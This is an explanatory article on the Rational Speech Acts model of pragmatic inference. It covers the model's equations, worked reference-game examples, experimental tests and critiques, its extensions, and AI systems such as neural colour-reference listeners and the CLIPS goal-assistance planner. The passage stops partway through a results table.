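# The Rational Speech Acts Model: How Listeners and AI Systems Infer What a Speaker Means

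## The basic model and the experiment that introduced it

The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model is a mathematical account of how listeners work out what a speaker means. It belongs to pragmatics, the study of how context and the speaker's intentions add to or change what words literally say. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, two psychologists at Stanford University, introduced it in 2012 in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, a one-page paper in the journal *Science*. The model treats understanding as Bayesian inference, in which a listener starts with prior beliefs and updates them based on the speaker's choice of words. To do this, the listener considers which meaning would have led a sensible speaker to choose those words over others.

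*Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) gives the example of a man who complains that he hurt his finger. His listeners assume that he does not mean his thumb, because he would then have used the short, familiar word "thumb". Before the RSA model, the philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences like this by the expectation that speakers are helpful. In his account, speakers follow "maxims of conversation" by trying to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the occasion needs. A listener who expects this can infer what the speaker meant from what was said and what was left unsaid. The same reasoning leads from "some of the students passed" to "not all of them did", an inference that linguists call a scalar implicature.

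Grice's maxims are hard to turn into formal rules. Goodman and Frank's 2016 review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, adds that such informal theories predict only the direction of an effect, while experimental data are graded. RSA keeps Grice's assumption that speakers are helpful and takes its formal setting from the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games. In these games, a sender who knows the facts picks a signal, a receiver acts on it, and both benefit if the action fits the facts.

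### The three equations

The standard setting is a reference game, an experiment in which a speaker uses one word to refer to an object in a small set and a listener guesses which object the speaker means. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and says "blue". The word literally fits both the blue square and the blue circle. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle" and left no doubt, so "blue" is some evidence that the speaker means the blue square.

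RSA quantifies that evidence using three imagined people, each defined by one equation. In the equations, s is the object the speaker has in mind and u is the utterance. The sign ∝ means that we calculate the right-hand side for every option, then scale the results to add up to one.

The literal listener rules out only what the words make false and otherwise keeps prior beliefs:

L₀(s | u) ∝ true(u, s) × P(s)

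Here true(u, s) is 1 if the word fits the object and 0 otherwise. P(s) is the prior, the probability the listener gives each object before hearing the word.

The pragmatic speaker tends to choose words that would lead the literal listener to the intended object:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp( α × (log L₀(s | u) − C(u)) )

The inner bracket measures how useful the utterance is. It rises with the probability that the literal listener assigns to the right object after hearing the utterance, and it falls with the cost C(u), the effort of producing it. The rationality parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the most useful utterance. When α is zero, the speaker chooses at random among the true utterances, and as α grows, the speaker gets closer to always choosing the most useful one.

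The pragmatic listener reasons backwards from that speaker:

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

The model includes a literal listener, who takes words at face value, because otherwise the speaker would reason about a listener who reasons about a speaker, and so on without end.

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, derive the logarithm in the speaker's equation from the assumption that speakers want listeners' beliefs to match their own. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a speaker who knows which object is the right one, minimising that divergence is the same as maximising log L₀. Speakers who are unsure need the fuller version. Scontras and colleagues also recover three of Grice's maxims from the equation. If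 the literal listener has equal priors, a speaker's probability of choosing a word is a product of three factors. One is zero for false words (truthfulness), one shrinks as the word fits more objects (informativeness), and one shrinks as the word's cost term grows (economy).

### The blue square, worked through

When α is 1, the costs are zero and the priors are equal, a literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each. A speaker who means the circle can say "blue", which gives the literal listener a 0.5 chance of being right, or "circle", which gives certainty. This speaker therefore says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. A speaker who means the blue square can say only "blue" or "square", which are equally good, and says each half the time. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the probability that each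 speaker would say it, 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle, and gives the blue square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6.

That is a fairly weak inference, and α controls its strength. At α = 2, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" only one time in five, so the listener's probability for the blue square rises to about 0.71. As α grows very large, that probability approaches 1.

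Cost can cancel the inference. If "circle" were a hard word to produce, with a cost of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), a speaker who meant the circle would be no more likely to say "circle" than "blue", and the listener's probability would return to 0.5. The set of alternatives, the other things the speaker could have said, matters even more. If "circle" were removed from the speaker's vocabulary, a speaker who meant the circle would have to say "blue", so the listener would favour the circle by two to one. The experimenter fixes the alternatives in a laboratory game, but in ordinary language somebody has to decide what they are, which becomes a serious difficulty for AI systems built on the model.

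The prior can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the listener thinks the speaker is three times as likely to talk about the circle as about the blue square. The blue square's weight is then 1/2 × 1 and the circle's is 1/3 × 3, so the circle gets a probability of 0.67. The speaker's choice of word still lowers the circle's probability, since a literal listener with the same prior would have given it 0.75. Scontras and colleagues point out that a listener can draw the pragmatic inference and still believe the interpretation it counts against.

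### The 2012 experiment

Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one set of three objects and divided a bet of 100 among the possible answers. Each of the three groups corresponded to one part of the model. The 206 people in the speaker group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. The 276 people in the salience group were told that a speaker had used a word they did not know, and bet on which object it referred to. Frank and Goodman used these bets as the prior because they had no way to calculate beforehand which objects people expect to hear about. The 263 people in the listener group saw a real word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant.

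The objects varied on two features out of colour, shape and texture. In the *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman describe seven types of context, which differ in how many objects share the target's features. They range from the simplest, where the target is unique on both features, to the hardest, where all three objects are alike. The arrangement with the blue square is one of the seven. Frank and Goodman fixed α at 1 and gave all words the same cost, so they did not tune the speaker's equation to the data.

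The speaker group's average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. The salience bets alone did not predict the listener group's bets (a correlation of 0.19, not statistically significant). When Frank and Goodman combined the salience bets with the speaker model, as the third equation requires, the correlation with the listener group's bets was 0.99. Some of that correlation comes from easy cases. When a word fits only one object, the model predicts a bet of 100 on that object and 0 on the others, and almost any model would get those right. With predictions of 0 and 100 removed, the correlation was 0.87.

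### A literal listener does as well

These figures show that the model as a whole fits the data, but not that reasoning backwards from a speaker contributes to that fit. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, checked how many of the 2012 items called for such reasoning. In about a third of them, the literal meaning already picked out one object. In about 40%, reasoning could not settle which object was meant. In another 8%, it could cut three candidates to two. Only about 17% had the structure of the blue-square example, where pragmatic reasoning favours a single object.

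The 2012 study also did not compare RSA with a simpler model. Sikos and colleagues built one, a literal listener who discards the objects that the word does not fit and chooses among the rest according to the measured salience prior. Mathematically, this is RSA with α set to zero. They then ran three experiments, again with one judgement per person, but people chose an object instead of betting.

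The first experiment had 3,374 participants and 24 conditions. Speakers behaved much as RSA assumes, with a correlation of 0.93. For listeners, the correlation was 0.87 for RSA and 0.89 for the literal listener model, a small but statistically reliable advantage for the simpler model. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlations fell to 0.52 for RSA and 0.61 for the literal listener. On some items, pragmatic reasoning can narrow the options but not identify a single object. For example, a pragmatic listener who sees two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and is given the word "blue", should lean towards a boot, since a speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt". But 79% of people chose the mitt, which stands out. RSA still fitted these items well, with a correlation of 0.92, but only because the salience prior outweighed the speaker model. When all objects were given equal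 priors, the correlation was −0.99.

The second experiment gave 1,440 people only arrangements like the blue-square one. Overall, the two models performed about equally well, at 0.30 for RSA and 0.28 for the literal listener. RSA did better when the word was a colour (0.40 against 0.26) and worse when it was a shape (0.22 against 0.30). For the third experiment, with 811 people, Sikos and colleagues set the task in a story about defusing a villain's bomb, in case listeners had not cared enough to think. People rated this version as more engaging, but the models again performed about equally well, at 0.80 for RSA and 0.81 for the literal listener.

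The split between colours and shapes had already appeared in a 2015 study by Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke. The study, whose results Sikos and colleagues tabulate, used only the blue-square type of arrangement, with a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. A pragmatic listener with equal priors should favour the green circle, called the pragmatic referent, on hearing either "green" or "circle". The green circle was also the least salient object, with 0.12 of the salience choices, compared with 0.30 for the green square and 0.58 for the blue circle.

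The table gives the share of choices that went to the pragmatic referent. The two model columns come from putting each study's overall salience shares into the equations. The row for the second experiment covers its pictures of boots and mitts, not its geometric shapes.

| Study and type of word | Literal listener, measured prior | Basic RSA, α = 1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qing and Franke, colour ("green") | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
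| Qing and Franke, shape ("circle") | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Sikos and colleagues, experiment 1, colour | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Experiment 1, shape | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Experiment 2, colour | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Experiment 2, shape | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Experiment 3, colour | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Experiment 3, shape | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Sikos and colleagues read Qing and Franke's result for "circle" as a failure of pragmatic reasoning, since most people chose the conspicuous blue circle. That seems too harsh, because salience alone predicts that 17% would choose the green circle, and 35% did. For both words, people moved away from the literal prediction in the direction RSA predicts, and further than basic RSA allows. The newer experiments fit the model less well. Colour words still shifted choices towards the pragmatic referent in two of the three, but for shape words people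 chose it less often than even the literal listener would, which RSA cannot predict with any positive value of α.

Sikos and colleagues suggest that word class explains the difference. A noun like "boot" is the normal way to name a thing, so listeners don't question it, while a bare adjective like "blue" is odd enough to make them wonder why the speaker chose it. Basic RSA cannot represent this distinction.

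### Better settings, and different kinds of listener

Defenders of RSA can reply that the 2012 settings were only a starting point. There was never a strong reason to fix α at 1, and according to Linglib, an online library of linguistic models written for the proof checker Lean, Qing and Franke's own analysis firmly rejected that value. In their game, raising α to 2 changes the predictions to 0.50 for "green" and 0.34 for "circle", and raising it to 3 gives 0.64 and 0.48. Adjusting α can therefore match either observed figure, but no single value matches both. With α at 2.6 and a small cost of 0.3 on colour words, the model predicts 0.64 and 0.35, the same as the observed figures. This proves little by itself, because two adjustable numbers can always be made to fit two data points. But the cost has independent support, because speakers in the same study preferred shape words when both words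 were equally informative.

Sikos and colleagues doubt that such repairs work. They note that Qing and Franke's model comparison suggested that listeners ignore speakers' preference for nouns. They also argue that where a literal listener already outperforms RSA at α = 1, raising α only makes RSA worse, and this is true for their own shape-word data.

The choice of priors is also open to dispute. In *Bayesian data analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook on RSA, Franke refits Qing and Franke's data and shows that the model's fit depends on which listener has the salience prior. If the literal listener imagined by the speaker shares the pragmatic listener's salience prior, the model fails to reproduce the data it was fitted to. It does clearly better if the imagined listener has equal priors and only the pragmatic listener uses salience. It is also unclear what the salience task measures.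 Participants guess what a speaker would want to talk about, so, as Sikos and colleagues acknowledge, their "literal" rival model already includes some reasoning about speakers.

Franke and Degen gave the most informative reply by looking at individuals. They gave each listener 66 trials with pictures of monsters and robots in hats and scarves, and analysed 51 people. In a simple item, a robot and a green monster both wear red hats, and the speaker has no message for "robot". To choose the robot on seeing "red hat", a listener needs only to notice that the speaker had two ways to describe the monster and one way to describe the robot. The complex items had the same structure as the blue-square example, where the listener has to assume that the speaker prefers informative messages. People chose the right figure 77% of the time on simple items and 57% on complex ones, against 46% where the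 message was truly ambiguous. With fitted parameters (α of about 1.6 for listeners and 2.5 for speakers), RSA's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the average responses.

The averages hid large differences between listeners. Franke and Degen estimated that about 30% of listeners were literal, 56% stopped at the shallower reasoning that solves only the simple items, and about 14% reasoned as RSA's pragmatic listener does. Speakers were much more uniform, with an estimated 84% fitting RSA's pragmatic speaker. The 57% average on the complex items, though close to the textbook 0.6, therefore mixes different kinds of listeners rather than describing a typical one. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reviews these data and notes that individuals were fairly consistent, either choosing at chance on a given type of item or picking the right figure at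 least three times in four. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg (2026) found that logical reasoning ability and Theory of Mind, the capacity to reason about what other people think, had positive effects on performance.

How deeply people reason also depends on experience. In a follow-up with 120 people, *Speak before you listen*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) had half of them play the speaker before playing the listener. More trials as a listener did not make people choose the pragmatic referent more often, but playing the speaker first did, and across all trials it did so for shape words as well as colour words. Among those who had played the speaker first, listeners' answers correlated at 0.98 with RSA, using the speakers' actual choices in place of the second equation, and at 0.80 with the literal listener. Franke and Degen's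 listeners had also begun with four practice turns as speaker. Sikos and colleagues think that choosing words for someone else shows people what being informative means in this game, and that they then expect it of their partner.

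## Extending the model to what the listener does not know about the speaker

The listener in the basic model is unsure about only one thing, which object the speaker means. In real conversation, listeners may also be unsure what the speaker has seen, which question the speaker is answering, what the speaker means by a word, or what the speaker takes for granted. Most extensions of RSA deal with this through one change to the pragmatic listener's equation. The listener infers the meaning and a fact about the speaker together:

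L₁(s, x | u) ∝ S₁(u | s, x) × P(s) × P(x)

Here s is still the meaning, but it can now be any state of the world, not just an object. The term x is the unknown fact about the speaker, and P(x) is the probability the listener gave it before hearing the speaker. The listener looks for the combination of s and x that best explains the speaker's choice of words. Adding up the probabilities over every value of x gives the listener's beliefs about s alone. If the listener already knows x, its value goes directly into the speaker's equation.

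### Four cookies

*The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) explains several of these extensions with one example. Alex had four cookies and is equally likely to have eaten zero, one, two, three or four of them. The speaker can say that Alex ate "none", "some" or "all" of the cookies. "Some" is literally true even if Alex ate all four, so a literal listener who hears it assigns a probability of 0.25 to each number from one to four.

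If Alex ate all four cookies, a literal listener who hears "all" is certain of that, while one who hears "some" gives it a probability of only 0.25. With α at 1, the speaker then says "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20% of the time. If Alex ate one, two or three, only "some" is true, so the speaker always says it. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives four cookies a probability of 0.2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2), or about 0.06. This drop from 0.25 to 0.06 is RSA's version of the scalar implicature from "some" to "not all". In traditional accounts, a listener either draws the inference or doesn't, whereas in RSA it comes in degrees.

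The graded version helps with what linguists call the symmetry problem. The speaker could also have said "some but not all", which, like "all", is more informative than "some". A listener who follows the traditional reasoning should conclude that "all" and "some but not all" are both false, which is impossible if "some" is true. In RSA, the extra alternative only weakens the inference from "some" to "not all". If the model puts no extra penalty on the longer phrase, the probability that Alex ate all four is about 0.13, and it falls back towards 0.06 as the penalty grows.

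### What the speaker has seen

The speaker in the cookie example knows how many cookies Alex ate. A speaker who had seen only part of the plate might say "some" simply because "all" could turn out to be false. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, handle this by replacing the usefulness of an utterance with its expected usefulness. The speaker makes an observation o, which may leave several states possible, and averages over them:

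S₁(u | o) ∝ exp( α × E[log L₀(s | u)] )

E stands for an average over the possible states, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks each one is. The listener knows how many things the speaker looked at but not what the speaker found, so the listener averages over the possible findings.

Suppose there are three letters, and the speaker has opened two and found a check in each. If the third letter is empty, "all of the letters have checks" is false. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes the average over the possible contents of the third letter minus infinity too, so this speaker never says "all". The speaker says "some", and would have said the same after finding only one check. "Some" is therefore equally likely whether two or three letters contain checks, and the listener has no reason to conclude "not all".

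Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this online with 50 people. In one of their stories, letters to Laura's company almost always contain checks, and three letters arrive. Participants bet $100, divided among the possible numbers of checks. Laura then told them on the phone how many letters she had looked at (one, two or three) and that some of the letters had checks inside, and they bet again. The story made checks common because, if they were rare, a low bet on three would show only that people never expected three.

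Participants also bet on whether Laura knew exactly how many letters had checks, and many did not assume she was ignorant when she had looked at only one or two of the three letters. The average bet that she knew was 27 when she had looked at one letter, 35 when she had looked at two and 93 when she had looked at all three. Goodman and Stuhlmüller first analysed only the trials where people bet at least 70 on the expected answer. Judging from their test statistics, this left 105 of the 150 trials, including 44 of the 50 in which Laura had looked at all three letters but only 61 of the 100 in which she had looked at one or two.

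In the remaining trials, people inferred "not all" only when Laura had seen all three letters. In that case, they bet far less on three checks than on two. When she had seen only one or two letters, their bets on two and three checks did not differ significantly, and they bet more on three than when she had seen all the letters.

The second experiment, also with 50 people, used number words and gave a more informative result. Goodman and Stuhlmüller adopt the view that "one" literally means "at least one", and that listeners infer "exactly one" in the same way that they infer "not all". Suppose Laura has looked at two of three letters and says that one has a check. If both had contained checks, she would have said "two", so one of them must be empty and the total cannot be three. But the unopened letter may hold a check, so the total could be one or two. As this reasoning predicts, people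 bet significantly more on one than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. A simpler theory, in which listeners drop the inference whenever the speaker lacks full knowledge, would not predict that they rule out three but not two.

Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated with average bets at 0.96, with α set to 3.4 and the chance of a check to 0.62 to fit the data. The exclusions do not seem to explain the high correlation, since it was still 0.95 when Goodman and Stuhlmüller put back all the trials and used each person's own bets about the letters and about Laura's knowledge. The median correlation for individual participants was 0.75. However, these figures may come from a simpler model. Scontras and colleagues conclude from the published plots that Goodman and Stuhlmüller ran a version in which the speaker picks one possible state at random and describes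 it. Unlike the speaker in the equation, this one sometimes says things that could be false.

### The topic, and how exaggeration works

Speakers also fit their words to the topic of conversation, the question they are trying to answer, which linguists call the question under discussion. RSA represents a topic as a function q that turns each state into an answer. The speaker then tries to be informative only about that answer:

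S₁(u | s, q) ∝ exp( α × log L₀(q(s) | u) )

Suppose the question is whether Alex ate any of the cookies, and Alex ate all four. Either "some" or "all" would make the literal listener certain that the answer is yes, so they are equally useful, and the speaker says each half the time. If speakers may say only true things, a listener who hears "some" assigns a probability of 0.5 / 3.5, or about 0.14, to Alex having eaten all four, instead of 0.06. This fits the experiments Degen reviews, in which people infer "not all" more readily when the question makes "all" relevant.

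But this equation, unlike the basic model, allows the speaker to say something false. If Alex ate two cookies, "all" is false, but the equation treats it as just as useful as "some" because it also leads the literal listener to the right answer, "yes". Nobody would say "all" in this situation, so the modeller has to rule it out. To account for exaggeration, however, the model needs to allow false statements.

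In *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014) apply the model to remarks such as "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars." In their version, a state consists of what the kettle cost and whether the buyer thinks that was too much. The speaker may be talking about the price, the feeling or both, and the listener has to infer which.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a speaker has bought a kettle for either $50 or $1,000, and the listener initially gives $1,000 a probability of 0.01. Buyers who pay $50 are annoyed at the price 20% of the time, and buyers who pay $1,000 are annoyed 95% of the time. The speaker can say only "$50" or "$1,000", and is equally likely to be talking about the price or the feeling. A speaker talking about the price gives the real one. With α at 1, an annoyed speaker talking about the feeling says "$1,000" about 83% of the time, because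 that would leave a literal listener 95% sure of the annoyance, compared with 20% for "$50". Annoyed buyers of $50 kettles are much more common than buyers of $1,000 kettles, so a pragmatic listener who hears "$1,000" concludes that the kettle probably cost $50 (0.92) and that the speaker is probably annoyed (0.79, up from 0.21).

Kao and colleagues tested the full model on kettles, watches and laptops. To set the priors, they first asked people how likely various prices were for each item and how likely a buyer was to find each price too high. In the main experiment, participants read what a buyer said an item had cost and rated how likely various actual prices were. They took the stated price as an exaggeration more often when it was less plausible for that item, so "$1,000" should seem exaggerated more often for a kettle than for a laptop. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings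 at 0.968.

Participants in another experiment learned both the real price and the stated one, and rated how likely the buyer was to think the item too expensive. For the same real price, they rated this as more likely when the buyer had exaggerated. The correlation between their ratings and the model's predictions was lower here, at 0.775 over 45 combinations of real and stated price. But the ratings were noisy, with an average correlation of 0.833 between random halves of the data, so the model had little room to do better.

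Kao and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see what each one did. A listener who considered only one topic, the exact price, believed that the kettle cost $1,000, even with the same information about how people feel about prices. Without the measured price priors, the model no longer distinguished kettles from laptops. The full model also reproduced people's loose reading of round numbers, in which "1,000" can mean 1,001, but only when sharp numbers were assumed to take more effort to say than round ones. These comparisons are better evidence than the correlations because they show that the listener must infer the topic to recognize exaggeration. According to Goodman and Frank, similar models account for irony and simple metaphors such as "John is a shark".

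### Uncertain word meanings

So far, the speaker and listener have agreed on what every word literally means. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, drop this assumption. Their listener considers several possible lexicons, which give words different literal meanings. For example, "some" might have its usual meaning of "at least one" in one lexicon and the narrower meaning "some but not all" in another. The listener works out what a speaker using each lexicon would have said, then infers the lexicon and the state of the world together.

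One reason for this step is that speakers often use a longer phrase to hint at something unusual. "She got the car to start" suggests trouble, while "she started the car" does not. If both phrases have the same fixed meaning and differ only in length, the basic speaker prefers the shorter one by the same margin whatever happened, so the listener learns nothing about what happened from hearing the longer one. If the meanings are not fixed, the listener can settle on a lexicon that keeps the longer phrase for the unusual case.

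Sentences like "Exactly one letter is connected with some of its circles" pose a harder problem. Some people take this to mean that exactly one letter is connected with some but not all of its circles. On that reading, the sentence can be true even if another letter is connected with all of its circles. The sentence would then be literally false, because two letters would be connected with at least one of their circles. Basic RSA can only shift probability among states where the sentence is literally true, so it cannot produce this interpretation.

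Christopher Potts and colleagues tested sentences of this kind in a series of large experiments published in 2016. Goodman and Frank report that people did arrive at such readings, which basic RSA could not capture, and that a model with uncertain word meanings fitted the overall pattern well. A rival explanation is that the grammar itself can add a silent "only" inside the sentence. Degen describes a 2020 study in which Michael Franke and Leon Bergen let the grammar generate the possible readings and used RSA to choose among them. This combination explained a set of such judgements better than either approach alone.

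### Remarks that clash with what everyone knows

Strong expectations cause a different problem. Suppose everyone knows that Alex nearly always finishes the plate, so four cookies have a prior of 0.9 and the other numbers share the rest equally. In the basic model, hearing "some" lowers the probability of four only to 0.85. The prior directly favours four cookies. It also makes "some" almost as informative as "all" to a literal listener with the same expectations, so the speaker has less reason to say "all".

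In *Wonky worlds*, Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) found that listeners given sentences such as "Some of the marbles sank", about marbles thrown into a pool, tend to conclude that some did not sink. Basic RSA predicts that listeners will go on believing that all of them sank, because marbles almost always sink. They conclude that the basic model greatly overestimates the influence of world knowledge.

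Degen, Tessler and Goodman fix the model by letting the listener doubt the background beliefs. The unknown x is now whether the world is normal or "wonky". The usual prior applies in a normal world, while every outcome is equally likely in a wonky one. "Some" would be odd to say if marbles always sank, so hearing it is evidence that the world is wonky. In the cookie example, a listener who starts with even odds on a wonky world ends up giving four cookies a probability of about 0.41 instead of 0.85. The revised model predicted people's interpretations much better and also tracked their judgements of how odd the situation was.

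Adding a variable has now fixed a failure of the model three times in this section, counting exaggeration and the sentence about letters and circles. It is fair to ask whether any result could count against RSA. Modellers choose the alternatives, the possible topics, the candidate lexicons and the fallback beliefs, and they can often repair a failure in more than one way. For example, a listener who hears that some of the marbles sank could doubt either that marbles always sink or that the speaker chooses words sensibly. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, by He and Kaiser, models each kind of doubt separately and then both at once.

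Proponents of RSA partly accept this. Degen calls it a framework or research programme, and Goodman and Frank say it gives researchers a range of hypotheses to compare with data. Individual models can fail, as the basic one did with the marbles. Some additions deserve more trust than others. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's expected usefulness adds no adjustable number, and it correctly predicted the halfway result for "one". Kao and colleagues measured their priors separately. The wonky world is less secure because, as Degen acknowledges, researchers have not settled which beliefs listeners should fall back on. Researchers can look for evidence against RSA as a whole by testing a prediction that all its pragmatic listeners share, such as the one about speakers who choose their words without much thought.

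### Child speakers and a random one

In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) asked whether people read a message differently when they think it comes from a child. Their reference game used the simple type of item from Franke and Degen's study. For example, the message "red" fits both a red square and a red triangle, but the speaker can send "triangle" and not "square", so "red" should mean the square. Participants believed that the sender was either an adult or a four-year-old, and divided 100 points among the objects.

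In the first experiment, with 79 people, the square received an average of 70.8 points when the sender was an adult and 57.3 when it was a child. But the children in the cover story were sending messages to an alien, which might have affected the answers. A second experiment, with 160 people, replaced the alien with a photograph of a child, and the gap was smaller, with 70.7 points for the adult and 62.2 for the child. Another version with neither showed no clear effect. People seem to adjust to the speaker only when something helps them picture who that is.

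Mayn and colleagues model this with a listener who is unsure whether the speaker chooses the best message or picks any true message at random. The more the listener suspects random choice, the weaker the inference should be, but it should never vanish. A random speaker always says "red" for the square, which has no other message, but only half the time for the triangle. "Red" therefore still favours the square by two to one, and any RSA listener who reasons about the speaker at all should give the square at least 67 points. Both averages for the child sender fall below that. Some participants may have been literal listeners, as Franke and Degen found in their game, and even with an adult sender about 41% said they were guessing.

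Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, tested the two-to-one prediction directly. They told participants that the sender was a simple computer program that picks any true message at random. Of the 79 people they analysed, at least 65% in every condition split their points evenly between the two possible objects. Only one person came close to two-thirds in the first half of the experiment, and five did in the second. Training half of the participants to list every message that was true of each object did not help. They got 95% of the messages right in practice, but most still answered 50–50.

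An even split could be correct if people assumed that the program talks more often about objects that have more messages, but Mayn and colleagues doubt that many people assumed anything so complicated. They point out that RSA currently cannot describe a listener who thinks about what the speaker intends but does not weigh the alternatives correctly. They do not think that RSA, as a model of rational speakers, necessarily has to cover such listeners.

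## AI systems with an explicit model of the person giving instructions

RSA must be given a list of possible meanings, a list of possible utterances and a table of which utterances are true of which meanings. For the blue square and the two other objects, that table has twelve entries. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁵ five-word strings. The speaker's equation compares each utterance with all the others, so an exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible. If sentences can be any length, the list is infinite, as Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) point out in *Colors in Context*. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, a survey by Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), names the fixed set of candidate utterances as a key limitation of RSA.

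### Sampling the alternatives

Monroe and colleagues replaced the hand-written lists with neural networks. For training data, they had pairs of people play an online reference game with three patches of colour. The speaker could type anything, and 948 games produced 53,365 messages, including "drab green not the bluer one".

They trained two networks on these messages. The listener network takes a description, estimates which region of colour space it refers to, and scores the three patches against that region. It replaces the literal listener, so nobody has to write a table of which descriptions are true of which colours. The speaker network takes the three colours and generates a description of the target, one word at a time.

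To interpret a message, the system samples eight descriptions from the speaker network for each of the three colours and adds the person's actual message. These 25 candidates stand in for everything the person could have said. The system then applies the RSA equations as before, starting from the listener network's scores. It repeats the process with eight sets of samples and averages the results.

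In one round, the patches were an ordinary blue, a bright cyan and a purplish brown, and the speaker wrote "blue". The listener network gave the cyan a probability of 91%. But a speaker who meant the cyan could have used several good descriptions, such as "brightest", while hardly any of the sampled descriptions led the network to the ordinary blue. The pragmatic listener therefore gave a probability of 68% to the ordinary blue, which was the correct patch.

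The gains were modest. On Monroe and colleagues' development data, the listener network alone was right 83.30% of the time, and adding the RSA steps raised this to 83.95%. Blending the listener network with the speaker network's probabilities helped more, giving 84.72%. This is probably because the speaker network takes all three colours into account, while the listener network interprets the description without seeing them. The full combination scored 86.98% on the final test, compared with 85.08% for the listener network and 91.08% for people.

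Pretrained language models can now replace both networks. The system in *(RSA)^2* (2025) samples 50 alternative utterances from a language model and uses a model's probabilities for the literal listener. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent that recommends what to say in a given situation by generating candidates, scoring them with separate calls to the model and sampling one.

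Language models seem to be better at proposing alternatives than at evaluating them. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) used language models inside three hand-built models of pragmatics. The language models reliably proposed suitable alternatives, but in evaluating them they were better at intuitive judgements than at the formal measures that theories call for. The RSA step may also add little once the listener is a strong language model. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), a study of clue-giving and guessing, adding RSA did not necessarily make models' guesses more accurate or more like people's.

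### From objects to goals

An assistant often has to work out a person's goal as well as which object a word refers to. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that is built to do this. In the main test, a person in a grid of rooms wants one of four coloured gems. Locked doors often block the way, and each opens only with a key of the same colour. The assistant watches the person move, receives an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?", and has to help. The instruction can be ambiguous, as in one puzzle that has three red keys.

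CLIPS begins with a prior that gives each gem the same probability. For each gem, it works out a plan for the person and the assistant together, because it assumes that the person is thinking of them as a team. This plan predicts how the person will move:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp( −β × expected cost of reaching the goal after that action )

The number β does for actions what α does for words: the higher it is, the more reliably the person takes the best route.

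The plan also predicts what the person will say. CLIPS lists the important steps ahead, such as handing over a key, and assumes that the person mentions a random few of them. A language model then estimates how likely somebody who wanted to mention those steps would be to use the words that the assistant received. Put together, these give the posterior, the probability of each goal after the evidence:

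P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person walks left, which is four times as likely for someone who wants the yellow or blue gem as for someone who wants the red or green one. They then ask for a red key, which is ten times as likely for someone who wants the yellow or red gem. The probability that they want the yellow gem would be 0.4 based on the movement alone, 0.45 based on the words alone, and 0.73 based on both.

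CLIPS does not use the assistant's own movements to infer the person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far would treat its own inaction as evidence that the person's goal needs no help.

Finally, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain possible. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the person wants the blue gem and a 0.4 probability that they want the green one, and they ask the assistant to unlock "the red door" when there are two red doors. Unlocking the first would leave the person 6 steps from the blue gem but 16 from the green one, a weighted average of 10. Unlocking the second would leave them 8 steps from either gem. CLIPS would unlock the second door, although the first is better for the more likely goal.

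CLIPS models the speaker more crudely than RSA does. Its speaker mentions a few steps at random, without considering how a listener will interpret the words. CLIPS therefore identifies the right red key mostly by working out which one the person needs, and makes little use of what the person could have said instead.

Tan and colleagues compared CLIPS with versions that used only the person's words or only the person's actions. They also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and two literal assistants, which carried out the instruction without considering the person's goal. One hundred people also each judged 15 of the 30 puzzles. In the table, precision is the share of chosen keys and doors that were correct, and recall is the share of correct ones that were chosen.

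| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal, most efficient choice | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
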